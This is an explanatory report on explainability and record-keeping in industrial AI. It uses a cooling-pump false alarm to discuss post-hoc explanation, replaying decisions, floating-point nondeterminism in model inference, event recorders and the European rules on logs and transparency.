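# Explainability as a requirement for industrial AI: inspecting decisions, replicating them, and the limits of post-hoc explanation

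## Industrial AI and the demand that its decisions be explained

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence used to make, move, maintain or control physical things. Most of it is machine learning, which means a program derives its decision rules from recorded examples instead of following rules written by engineers. *AI Trustworthiness in Manufacturing* (Ahangar, Farhat and Sivanathan, 2025) names predictive maintenance (forecasting a failure early enough to repair the machine first), quality control and supply chain planning as the areas where AI is changing factories. HVM Catapult, a network of British manufacturing research centers, reports trials of six systems in *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026). Two use cameras, one to find flaws in woven composite fabric and the other to check bolts in an assembly. A third reads ultrasound signals for hidden defects. The other three are a model for high-temperature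 furnaces, a model that estimates the thickness of a battery electrode on a moving line, and a language model that turns typed instructions into commands for an inspection robot.

Some industrial AI systems advise a person, and others act on the machine directly. Both kinds make mistakes, and engineers, customers and authorities then expect the firm that built or ran the system to explain the system's decision.

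Take a pump that moves cooling water through a chemical plant. One sensor on the housing of its bearing measures temperature and another measures vibration. Every minute a model takes in the last hundred readings from each sensor and puts out a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the chance that the bearing will fail within two weeks. Above 0.8 an alarm sounds. One night it does. The operator stops the pump, the production line behind it stands idle for six hours, and the mechanic who opens the housing finds a sound bearing. The plant manager wants to know why the alarm went off. (The opposite error, silence before a bearing seizes, costs more and raises the same question.)

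### Why engineers call such a model a black box

Suppose an engineer had written the alarm by hand, to sound when the temperature passes 85 °C and the vibration passes 7 millimeters per second. Anyone who can read that rule can work out when the alarm will sound. In *AI and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley calls older AI, which consisted of explicit rules like this, transparent by design in a sense, because a person could inspect the code and derive the output from it.

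A neural network has no such line to read. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise: h = max(0, w·x + b). Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's outputs fit the recorded examples. A small network for the pump, with 200 inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output, has 17,089 weights and constants, and no single one of them stands for "worn outer ring" or "too little grease".

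Large sets of decision trees present the same difficulty for a different reason. One tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions (is the temperature above 71 °C? did the vibration rise in the last hour?) that a mechanic could easily follow. But a typical model adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees. With 500 trees, each six questions deep, a single alarm depends on 3,000 comparisons.

If the supplier hands over the model, the plant can print every weight and activation. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that such a printout is in a sense a perfectly truthful explanation, but that nobody can understand or use it for any but the most trivial problems. Whether a model is a "black box" therefore depends on the person looking at it as well as on the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this in its definition, in which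 opacity varies between developers, domain experts and end users.

Kroll disputes this view in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, arguing that software can always be understood at a higher level, through its design and purpose and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. He also argues that powerful institutions, more than the technology, turn systems into black boxes. For the pump, his argument is at least half right. The plant can find out what the supplier built the model to do, which records it was trained on and how often its alarms have been correct. If the supplier refuses to share this information, the obstacle is the contract rather than the model's mathematics. But even with all of it, the manager would still not know what set off the alarm on that particular night.

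High accuracy may not be enough reason for a plant to trust a model it cannot explain. In the HVM Catapult trials, a fabric inspection system scored 96% at identifying images of defective samples, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When the testers compared the regions it marked as abnormal with the locations of the actual flaws, the score fell to about 81%. They concluded that the model might be reacting to background noise or image artifacts, and so risked giving the right answer for the wrong reason. The lower score does not prove this, since locating a flaw is harder than detecting one. But a model that does rely on the background will fail when the background changes, and testing it on old images will not reveal the problem.

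### Five words that overlap

An *explainable* system is one whose outputs can be justified with reasons a person can understand. Those reasons may come from the model's own workings or from a separate procedure, run after training, that leaves the model unchanged. Researchers call the result of such a procedure a post-hoc explanation. An *interpretable* model doesn't need one, because it is simple or structured enough for a person to follow its computation directly, as with the hand-written pump rule. *Transparent* is the broadest term and describes how far the owner opens the system's workings, data and purpose to others. A single decision is *retraceable* if the records of inputs, model version, settings, output and human actions are good enough to follow it back. *Accountable* applies to people and firms, and means that an identifiable party has to answer for the decision and faces consequences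 if the answer is inadequate.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. The plant may have a flawless log of the night's alarm, which makes the alarm retraceable even if the network that raised it is uninterpretable. A post-hoc method may then explain the alarm by identifying vibration as the main cause. But if the supply contract excludes all claims over false alarms, the plant may have that explanation and still be unable to hold anyone outside the plant accountable for the six lost hours.

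The literature does not use these terms consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the two interchangeably. Those who distinguish them do so in different ways. *Transparent AI* (2025) uses interpretability for how a model works internally and explainability for why it made a particular decision. Practitioners seem to lean the same way, at least in language processing. In 10 of the 15 interviews in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, regardless of its output in a given case. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes transparency from explainability partly by audience. It calls a system transparent if people without technical training can understand it, and explainable if experts in the field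 can.

This loose terminology has practical consequences. A purchase contract that asks for a "transparent" pump alarm could mean a readable model, a complete log or a sentence on the operator's screen, and a supplier could deliver the cheapest of these in good faith. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* goes further, arguing that the looseness lets defenders of explanation methods change their position when critics test the methods.

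### Where the requirement comes from

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) gave an influential definition of transparency as the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce" how an AI system makes decisions and adapts to its surroundings. She also extended it to the governance of the data. Describing, inspecting and reproducing a decision are different tasks. For example, an engineer might reproduce the pump alarm exactly by feeding the stored readings to the same model again, but understand it no better.

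Dignum paired transparency with accountability, meaning the need to explain and justify decisions, and required that decisions be derivable from the algorithms used. In the same article, Dignum argued that the deep learning of the time could not meaningfully link decisions to inputs, and so could not meet this requirement. *Responsible Autonomy*, another 2017 paper by Dignum, added that a clear chain of responsibility should link a system's decision to its user, owner, manufacturer and developer.

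Two years later, the European Commission took up the demand in its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guidelines, which set out seven requirements after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. Dignum had grouped several ideas under one word, and the guidelines divide them among separate requirements. Transparency includes traceability and explanations suited to the person who receives them. Technical robustness and safety includes reproducibility. Accountability includes the ability to audit algorithms, data and design processes, as well as redress for those whom a system harms. In 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist for firms. Binding rules came later; the guidelines were voluntary and defined explainability only loosely. *Explaining the black box* (2020), which quotes the group's principle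 of "explicability", observed that neither law nor ethics had a precise definition of AI explainability.

AI4DI, a research project with EU funding, carried the demand into the factory. Vermesan, De Luca and colleagues, in *Ethical Considerations and Trustworthy Industrial AI Systems*, present its fifteen requirements for "industry-grade" AI, and four of them concern answering for decisions:

- Explainable: people must be able to comprehend a decision in order to track down a failure and to assess the decision. The system has to supply enough information for this, or possibly the explanation itself.
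- Transparent: people must be able to inspect and understand the system's state, actions and decisions at any moment. The project expects help here from digital twins, software copies that mirror the state of the real equipment.
- Accountable: someone must answer for the output, for instance the supplier.
- Verifiable: it must be possible to validate, verify and certify the system to the same standards as the older equipment it joins.

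The separation is useful because a pump alarm can pass one of these tests and fail the next. A certified model with a low rate of false alarms may still not show the mechanic where to look. But Vermesan and colleagues do not maintain the separation throughout the chapter. They later describe transparency as a system's ability to give a satisfactory explanation for its decisions, which is very nearly what the list calls "explainable".

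### Who asks, and what they ask

An operator on the night shift has minutes to decide whether to stop the pump. A process engineer has days to find out whether the model responds to wear or only to something that occurs alongside it. Before the system goes into service, a safety assessor looks for evidence that it bases its alarms on physically meaningful signs. In the ultrasound case, HVM Catapult adds that inspectors must be able to contest what the model flags. A customer whose delivery was late, or came from a batch that overheated, wants to know whether the plant acted properly, and a court wants to know who is liable.

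One explanation is unlikely to serve every purpose, and for some purposes a false one may be enough. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit any decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. An explanation is *faithful* to the degree that it matches what the model computes, and *plausible* to the degree that it looks right to a person. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible explanation may even be the better choice when a service robot has puzzled its owner, but that forensic and compliance work needs the true reason. They add that the recipient may have no way to tell which kind of explanation they have been given, which is a problem for a court.

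After a bad decision, accountability comes down to four questions:

1. What happened?
2. Why did the system give that output?
3. Whose fault was it?
4. Will it happen again?

Records establish what happened, including the readings, the model version, the alarm threshold, and what the operator did and when. Most research on explanation instead addresses why the model produced a given output.

Even a perfect explanation of a model may not settle who is at fault. Suppose a vibration sensor has worked loose, and a faithful explanation traces the model's alarm to vibration. The blame could still lie with the contractor who fitted the sensor, the plant that skipped an inspection, or the supplier who never tested the model on a loose sensor. According to Vermesan and colleagues, industry assigns responsibility to one of the parties to the business agreement, whether the owner, developer, manufacturer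 or operator. They warn of a gap in responsibility when a system keeps learning in service, because its behavior then depends as much on its surroundings as on what its developer programmed.

Whether the error will recur depends on how the model was trained. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations of how training produced the model, and found in 2018 that researchers had largely forgotten the latter. If all the bearing failures in the pump's training records happened in summer, the model may have learned to treat warm weather as a sign of wear. "The temperature was high" would then correctly explain one night's false alarm, but the plant would need to know the history of the training data to expect more in the next heat wave. In HVM Catapult's ultrasound trial, explanations of how the model used its inputs looked right but did not reveal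 the limits of its training. Defect peaks in the signal counted toward a defect and the signature of normal material counted against it, yet the model failed on anything other than the specific composite ply it was trained on.

Remedial accountability comes after a system has caused damage. The Alan Turing Institute ranks it below anticipatory accountability, which is the care a project team takes over its choices before the system is used to make any decisions.

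### How a factory differs from a bank or a clinic

Much of the thinking about explanation developed around decisions about people. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, gives the primary aim as justifying a result to the individual whose interests are at stake. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) lists questions that person might ask, including "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently next time. A refused borrower has good reason to ask these questions, and a patient has good reason to ask similar ones. In a plant, a decision may instead concern a part such as a bearing, and the questions come mostly from people who have to repair, approve or pay for something.

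Engineers have an advantage over the borrower because they partly know the causes. A worn bearing rubs, and the friction produces heat and vibration. If an alarm is attributed to falling vibration, an engineer has grounds to suspect either the model or the explanation. In the HVM Catapult trials, testers used this kind of knowledge to check that the battery electrode model's thickness estimates moved in one consistent direction as roller pressure changed, and that its most influential inputs were consistent with the known physics of rolling and ultrasound. Medicine has some knowledge of this sort, though it is often less complete, and lending has very little.

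Sensor readings are also correlated, because one physical cause can affect many sensors. Wear raises temperature and vibration together, and so does a heavy load on a healthy pump. Since the two readings rise and fall together in the training records, a model can do equally well by relying on either. Two networks with the same accuracy might therefore raise the same alarm, one mainly because of temperature and the other mainly because of vibration, and a mechanic could not safely treat either explanation as a diagnosis of the bearing.

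Industrial AI decisions also affect people nearby, often workers. A mechanic with a hand inside a machine's housing depends on the alarm for safety, and an operator who has sat through nine false alarms has to decide whether to act on the tenth. The decision isn't about them in the way a loan decision is about the borrower, but they can be hurt by it. If the operator ignores a real alarm, investigators will ask why the operator ignored it as well as why the model raised it.

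## Inspecting a decision and replicating it

After the false alarm on the cooling pump, the plant may be able to inspect the model's decision, replicate it, or both. Inspecting the decision means examining the model's mechanism to learn how the readings led to the alarm. Replicating it means feeding the recorded readings to the same model with the same settings and checking whether the alarm sounds again.

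Suppose the supplier delivers the model inside a locked controller, and the model always gives the same output for the same readings. If the plant stored that night's readings, staff can feed them in again and get the same score, say 0.86, every time. But they can't see how the controller calculates it.

Now suppose the hand-written rule runs the alarm instead, and nobody logged the readings. An engineer can read the rule and conclude that both values were over their limits. But without that night's values, the engineer can't run the rule again or tell whether the temperature was one degree over its limit or 400 °C, which would have suggested a broken sensor.

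Inspections can also differ in depth. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes descriptive, logical and argumentative explanations of an algorithm. A descriptive explanation traces every step from input to output, as a log file does, and usually only programmers can read it. A logical explanation gives the reason for each step, so that testers can check the software against its specification. An argumentative explanation gives the data and the procedure that together account for the result, as the ballots and the counting method do for an election. With full access to the pump network, the plant could get a descriptive explanation within minutes. Kirat and colleagues consider argumentative explanations problematic for black boxes, so the plant might never get one.

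### Four things called replication

People use "replication" for at least four procedures, and each proves something different.

Replicating a decision usually means re-running the stored model on the stored input. If a pump-monitoring model returns its original score of 0.86 again, the log, the model file and the settings very probably belong together, because anyone who swapped the model or edited the readings afterwards would also have had to recalculate the score. A match doesn't show that the readings were accurate or that the model should have reacted to them. If a loose sensor produced false readings, they will set off the same alarm on every re-run.

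Retraining means building a new model from the original data by the original procedure. If the new pump model also raises the alarm, the alarm probably comes from the data and the method rather than from an accident of one training run. If it stays silent, that does not prove the supplier misreported how it trained the original, because repeating the same procedure on the same data can produce a different model. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network 1,000 times to sort scientific publications into seven classes, with identical inputs and only the order of certain additions free to vary. They got 1,000 different sets of weights, although all the models ended with similar average errors. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*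 (2024) notes that models trained on different types of processor can be about equally accurate and still make very different predictions.

Imitation means fitting a simpler surrogate model to the original's outputs. If the two agree closely, the surrogate can predict the original on the inputs tested, but it may rely on different variables. Because temperature and vibration tend to rise together, a surrogate that uses only temperature could match a pump model that uses only vibration.

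The last procedure is to derive the output by hand. With the hand-written rule, this takes seconds and is also an inspection, because the person doing it sees why the alarm sounded. The pump network requires 16,960 multiplications. At ten seconds each, an engineer would need 47 hours to arrive at 0.86, and would not understand any better how that number relates to the bearing.

### What a re-run needs

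A log that holds only the time of the alarm and the score is not enough for a re-run. For the pump, the plant would have to keep:

- the raw sensor readings, and also the preprocessed ones that entered the model, since a fault in the filtering or rescaling shows up only when an engineer compares the two
- the model weights in the exact version that was running that night
- the code and the version of every software library it uses
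- the type of processor
- the random seed (the number that starts a random-number generator), if any step involves chance
- the alarm threshold at that moment, because a score of 0.86 sets off an alarm at 0.8 but not at 0.9
- the system's internal state, for example a counter that delays the alarm until three high scores have come in a row
- the operator's actions, such as muting an earlier alarm or slowing the pump.

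Omitting even a minor item from a log can send an investigation in the wrong direction. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested how often language models' outputs differed between types of graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most large models. The template for one model, Llama 3.2, inserts the current date into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the date changed, and up to 37.6% of the prompts produced differing outputs that would otherwise have matched. The differences looked like an effect of the hardware. A log of the full text that reached the model would have revealed the cause, which a log of only what the users typed would have missed.

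### Why the same input can give a different output

Even with a complete log, a re-run may not match. Computers store most fractions only approximately and round the result of every addition. In double precision, a common format that keeps about 16 significant digits, the order of the additions can therefore change the last digit:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Suppose a system adds up three partial scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and sounds an alarm if the total is above 0.6. The alarm sounds if the program starts with 0.1 + 0.2, and stays silent if it starts with 0.2 + 0.3.

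A neural network performs thousands or billions of additions, which can be done in many orders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and produces 102 different totals.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) groups the reasons the order can change by what differs between the two runs. Sometimes the order changes even though nothing differs. In some GPU operations, the cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the same program can give different results twice in a row on the same machine. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues fixed their network's weights and left one such operation in place, about 12% of the output numbers changed between runs, with an average relative difference of under three parts in a million.

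A change of equipment or software can also alter the order. *EigenAI* (2026) finds causes in the mathematical libraries, the program that runs the model, and the processors, whose arithmetic differs slightly between generations. Shortly before they start, some programs time several ways of doing a calculation and keep the fastest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) cites a finding by Schlögl and colleagues that this auto-tuning is the root cause of small deviations in networks' outputs. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same auto-tuning search twice on one device, it chose a different method the second time for one of nine typical calculations.

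*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) also points out that two implementations can each repeat their own results perfectly and still disagree with each other. If the supplier's test bench and the plant's controller differ in this way, the supplier may fail to reproduce the alarm even though both firms can truthfully call their copy of the pump model deterministic.

A language model on a shared server may also answer the same request differently depending on how many other people are using the server, because the server processes requests from many users in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of a row of four numbers. If the row arrives alone, the software splits it between two parts of the chip to keep both busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If three other rows arrive with it, each part of the chip takes whole rows, and the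 sum becomes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two orders of addition can round differently, which may change the model's answer.

Thinking Machines Lab identified changes in batch size as the main reason language-model services give varying answers even with random word choice switched off. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, but changing the batch size changed the result. The common explanation had been that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that a language model producing text normally uses no operation that depends on finishing order.

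The lab then gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) were the same in all of them. Starting at the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the lab's engineers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

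Rounding matters when a score is close to the decision threshold. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes a similar point about medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless unless it changes the leading answer. The pump's score of 0.86 is far enough above the 0.8 threshold that a deviation of a few millionths will not stop the alarm, whereas a score of 0.8000001 might fall on either side of the threshold.

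Language models have many more chances to diverge, because they choose each token separately and each choice affects the next. If rounding changes any one token with probability p, the probability of at least one change in an answer of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is 63% for p = 0.001 and L = 1,000. Cooper and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions and three types of GPU. Depending on the model and question set, 31% to 100% of the questions produced different text on at least two of the GPU types. Cutting the rounding error to a tenth also cut the number of changed tokens to about a tenth, but no level of precision short of exactness would eliminate the changes. This makes the robot commands in HVM Catapult's language-model trial harder to replicate than a pump alarm, at least if the model runs on a shared server.

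Investigators also have to decide how closely a replayed decision must match the original. According to *DiFR* (2025), a checker can demand exact equality if the model, software and device are all fixed and the calculations do not depend on the batch. If the equipment varies, only a statistical comparison is likely to work. Plant operators who replay alarms on a different machine should therefore decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, because they may otherwise be tempted to choose the tolerance that suits their case.

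### What exact repetition costs

Engineers can remove most of this variation by forcing the additions into a fixed order, but this is often slower. Using an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU, Thinking Machines Lab took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers normally and 42 seconds with repeatable calculations, after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the repeatable mode of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

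Repeatability can also slow down answers for people who did not ask for it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server on which a single request for a repeatable answer forces the whole batch onto slower calculations, which cuts the server's output by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% with such calculations and developed a faster method. During text generation, it fills every batch to the same size with dummy entries, so that the fast calculations always run in the same order. One step for a batch of 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds normally, 88.4 with the slower repeatable calculations and 32.6 with their method. The method does not guarantee the same answers across different hardware or software versions.

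Cooper and colleagues addressed differences between GPU types by fixing the order of addition in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. All three GPU types then produced identical text in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set, and in the twelfth their answers differed on one question. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier one.

Most of these figures come from large language models, and many industrial models are far smaller. For the small network tested by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, repeatable operation raised the time per input from 2.17 to 3.92 milliseconds. A Groq chip, which always works in a fixed order, took 0.066 milliseconds, though two of the six researchers worked for a Groq subsidiary. A pump alarm that runs once a minute can easily spare two milliseconds, so speed would be a poor reason for a supplier to refuse to make it repeatable.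 Speed may be a better reason when the supplier provides a camera system for a fast production line or a language model that serves a whole factory.

### Models that keep learning after installation

Some models also change between the decision and the investigation. In *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017) observed that most systems of the time learned offline, with updates once a day or at best once an hour. They called for systems that learn continually to keep up with changing surroundings. Vermesan and colleagues worried that such systems create a gap in responsibility. There is also a practical problem, because if the pump model adjusts its weights every minute, the version that raised the alarm at 2:14 no longer exists at 2:15.

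The plant can save every version of a small model. The pump network's 17,089 weights and constants take up about 68 kilobytes at four bytes each, so a year of minute-by-minute copies would take up 36 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A language model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and saving it every minute would fill 23 terabytes a day.

The alternative for a large model is to save it occasionally, log the data behind every update, and later redo the updates from the last saved copy. This works only if the updates are repeatable. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* warns that auto-tuning can lead to different weights even when training starts from the same weights and uses the same data in the same order. LMSYS and its partners got two training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model to produce identical curves, but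 they first had to fix settings in several layers of software, which a plant can't do after an incident.

Continual learning also makes inspection harder. An argumentative explanation has to give both the data and the procedure, and Kirat and colleagues consider it a problem when the procedure changes with experience. A plant can avoid this problem by freezing the model and replacing it only at scheduled updates, but the model will adapt more slowly to a new lubricant or a worn pipe.

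### Using a re-run as an experiment

Replaying an error does not explain it. If a faulty model gives 0.86 again on a re-run, the plant still does not know why. But the re-run lets the plant test an explanation that someone else has offered.

Stoica and colleagues proposed building AI systems that can "record and faithfully replay" the computations behind a decision, and replay them with altered inputs. Their example is a false alarm from a security camera. An engineer masks parts of the recorded picture, runs the model again, and sees which masks weaken the alarm. The engineer can also search the archive for similar pictures that led to similar decisions. They call a decision explainable if someone can identify the properties of the input that were responsible for it and answer "what if" questions about it.

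Suppose the pump's supplier blames the false alarm on a burst of vibration that covers five readings. The plant replaces those five with typical values, leaves the other 195 unchanged and runs the model again. If the score falls from 0.86 to 0.35, the burst was a cause of the alarm, because nothing else changed. If it only falls to 0.85, the supplier's explanation is wrong or at best incomplete. Without the stored readings and a working copy of the model, the plant couldn't test the explanation.

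The test depends on repeatability, because a drop of 0.03 means nothing if re-runs already vary by 0.05. Even on a repeatable model, the results can mislead. Suppose the network raises the alarm when either the temperature or the vibration looks bad, and on that night both did. Replacing the temperature readings leaves the alarm on, and so does replacing the vibration readings, so an engineer who tests one sensor at a time will conclude that neither mattered. The alarm turns off only when both are replaced together. With 200 readings there are about 10^60 possible combinations to replace, so nobody can try them all.

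Altered inputs may also be unrealistic. The training records may contain no bearing that runs hot without vibrating, in which case the model's score for one is weak evidence of how it scores real bearings. The choice of replacement values matters for the same reason.

Replay is even more limited when the AI controls the machine instead of advising an operator. If the controller had slowed the pump at 2:14, the temperature at 2:20 would have been different, but the log only contains readings from what actually happened. The engineer can replay the model's single decision at 2:14, but would need a simulation of the pump to find out what a different decision would have led to.

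Replay can also help engineers judge whether an error will happen again. Stoica and colleagues suggest that if a data source turns out to be fraudulent, engineers could use replay to remove its influence on the model and redo the decisions. Similarly, if all the plant's recorded bearing failures came from summer, it could retrain the model on a better mix of seasons and rerun the data that triggered the false alarm. If the retrained model raises no alarm, that might be due to natural variation between training runs, so the plant would have to retrain several times before it could attribute the change to the new data.

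### Deciding in advance what to record

Inspecting or replicating a decision requires someone to have kept the right records before anything went wrong. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) points out that a party who may later have to account for a decision needs to choose beforehand what information to preserve.

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a standard recorder for robots, the "ethical black box", modeled on the flight data recorder. Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and a modern plane's recorder logs more than 1,000 parameters. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. They call the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one. It stores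 sensor data, commands to the motors, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, all with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behavior. Every recorder must also hold the name and contact details of a responsible person whom investigators can contact.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that if this device recorded the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible for a robot that reasons in explicit steps. For the pump network, the same recording would be complete, but it would consist of the outputs of 128 hidden units, which nobody could interpret.

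The 2022 draft doesn't guarantee that a decision can be re-run either. The field for the robot's decision and the reason for it is optional, as are those for sensor readings and the robot's version number. The draft has no standard field for model weights or software libraries, though manufacturers may add their own. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest, so the evidence may be gone if a fault is discovered weeks later. Each record has a simple checksum that detects accidental damage but would not stop someone from altering the record and recalculating the checksum. A plant that wants to replay its AI's decisions would have to record considerably more than the draft requires.

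A recorder on the machine also misses whatever happened before the machine was switched on. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often originate outside the model, for instance in the purpose someone uses it for or in the assumptions behind its design. They propose "reviewability", which means keeping technical and organizational records throughout a system's life so that others can assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. Their framework has twelve steps in four stages:

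| Stage | Steps to document | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Procurement, problem definition, impact assessment | Why the plant bought a two-week forecast, and what the contract says about false alarms |
| Model building | Data collection, preprocessing, training, testing | Which bearings and seasons the failure records cover |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Who set the threshold at 0.8, what the operator did, and what six idle hours cost |
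| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What the plant checked afterwards, and whom it told |

This kind of inspection follows the example of English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts generally examine how a decision was made rather than whether it was right, for example by checking that the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. A reviewer can often check the same things about an automated system without understanding the model's internal workings, by looking at the choice of inputs, the training data and how people used the output.

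Cobbe and colleagues wrote about decisions that affect people and organizations, such as credit and welfare decisions, but they expect their approach to work for other algorithmic systems. It seems to suit the pump well. If the threshold of 0.8 was too low for a pump whose stoppage idles a whole production line, the fault lies with whoever set it, and a record of that choice would show who that was.

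They don't recommend recording everything, because too much information can hide what matters as effectively as too little. Records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will ask for them. They also warn that incomplete records can make a problem seem to be in the wrong place. If the plant stores every number that passes through the network but keeps no record of the meeting where someone chose the threshold, investigators will probably look for the fault in the network, because the evidence is there.

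## What laws and standards require

Laws on AI do not usually require a plant to keep the readings behind a false alarm. This will change for some industrial systems between January 2027 and August 2028, as several European rules on records and transparency start to apply.

The binding European rules covered here do not name any method of post-hoc explanation. Only a draft guideline for drug factories does, and it applies to the tests a model undergoes before it goes into service. Even so, a common claim is that the law requires post-hoc explanation, and guides for engineers can give that impression. For example, the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to the EU's AI Act presents SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to an output.

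Four European texts matter most for industry. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers AI systems in general, and the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers machines, including those that AI controls. The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) governs compensation for people harmed by defective products. Annex 22 is a planned addition to the EU's guidelines on drug manufacturing.

| Provision | What a firm must do | Kind of duty | Status in December 2026 |
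|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Build in automatic event logs | Records that may help replication | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Enable users to interpret the output | Closest to inspection | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Enable people to oversee and stop the system | Neither | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain certain decisions to the people affected | Inspection of the procedure, not necessarily of the model | Applies on paper; effect before December 2027 unclear |
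| Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Keep safety decision data for one year and a log of software versions for five | Records that may help replication | Applies from January 20, 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | Disclose evidence to injured claimants | Neither, but gives claimants access to records | Covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 |
| Draft Annex 22, section 1 | Use only models that repeat their outputs | Replication | Draft |
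| Draft Annex 22, section 8 | Record and review the features behind test results | Inspection | Draft |

### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

The AI Act's main duties cover only high-risk systems. An industrial system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists the uses, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo an independent assessment.

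The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the Commission had interpreted the assessment condition broadly, so it covered more systems than businesses might have assumed. Weeks later, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to narrow the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimization or convenience do not count unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

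A camera that rejects scratched panels is therefore outside the class. The bolt-checking camera in HVM Catapult's trials is a harder case, because a missed bolt could hurt someone, but the camera is part of the production line, not the assembly it checks. The pump alarm's classification depends on what a missed bearing failure would cause. The alarm is a maintenance aid if the failure would only stop the line, but its failure endangers people if the loss of cooling water could make a reactor overheat.

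Even then, Articles 12 to 14 would not apply to it directly, because a pump is a machine. The omnibus moved machinery to a part of the act where those articles don't apply, and required the Commission to write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation by August 2, 2028. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres stay under the AI Act itself, but their makers can't yet be sure which of its requirements will apply, because the Commission has until August 2027 to decide where existing product law gives enough protection to replace some of them.

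The omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A type of system that reaches the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A supplier of pressure equipment who sells the first unit in July 2028 can therefore keep selling identical units for years without adding the logs.

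### Logs, interpretable output and oversight

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers (the firms that develop the systems) and deployers (the firms that use them) must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act prescribes minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For an AI system that protects a gas network, a log of alarms, faults and times might well be enough. A firm could therefore comply with Article 12 without being able to replicate any of its system's decisions, because nobody can re-run a decision from such a log.

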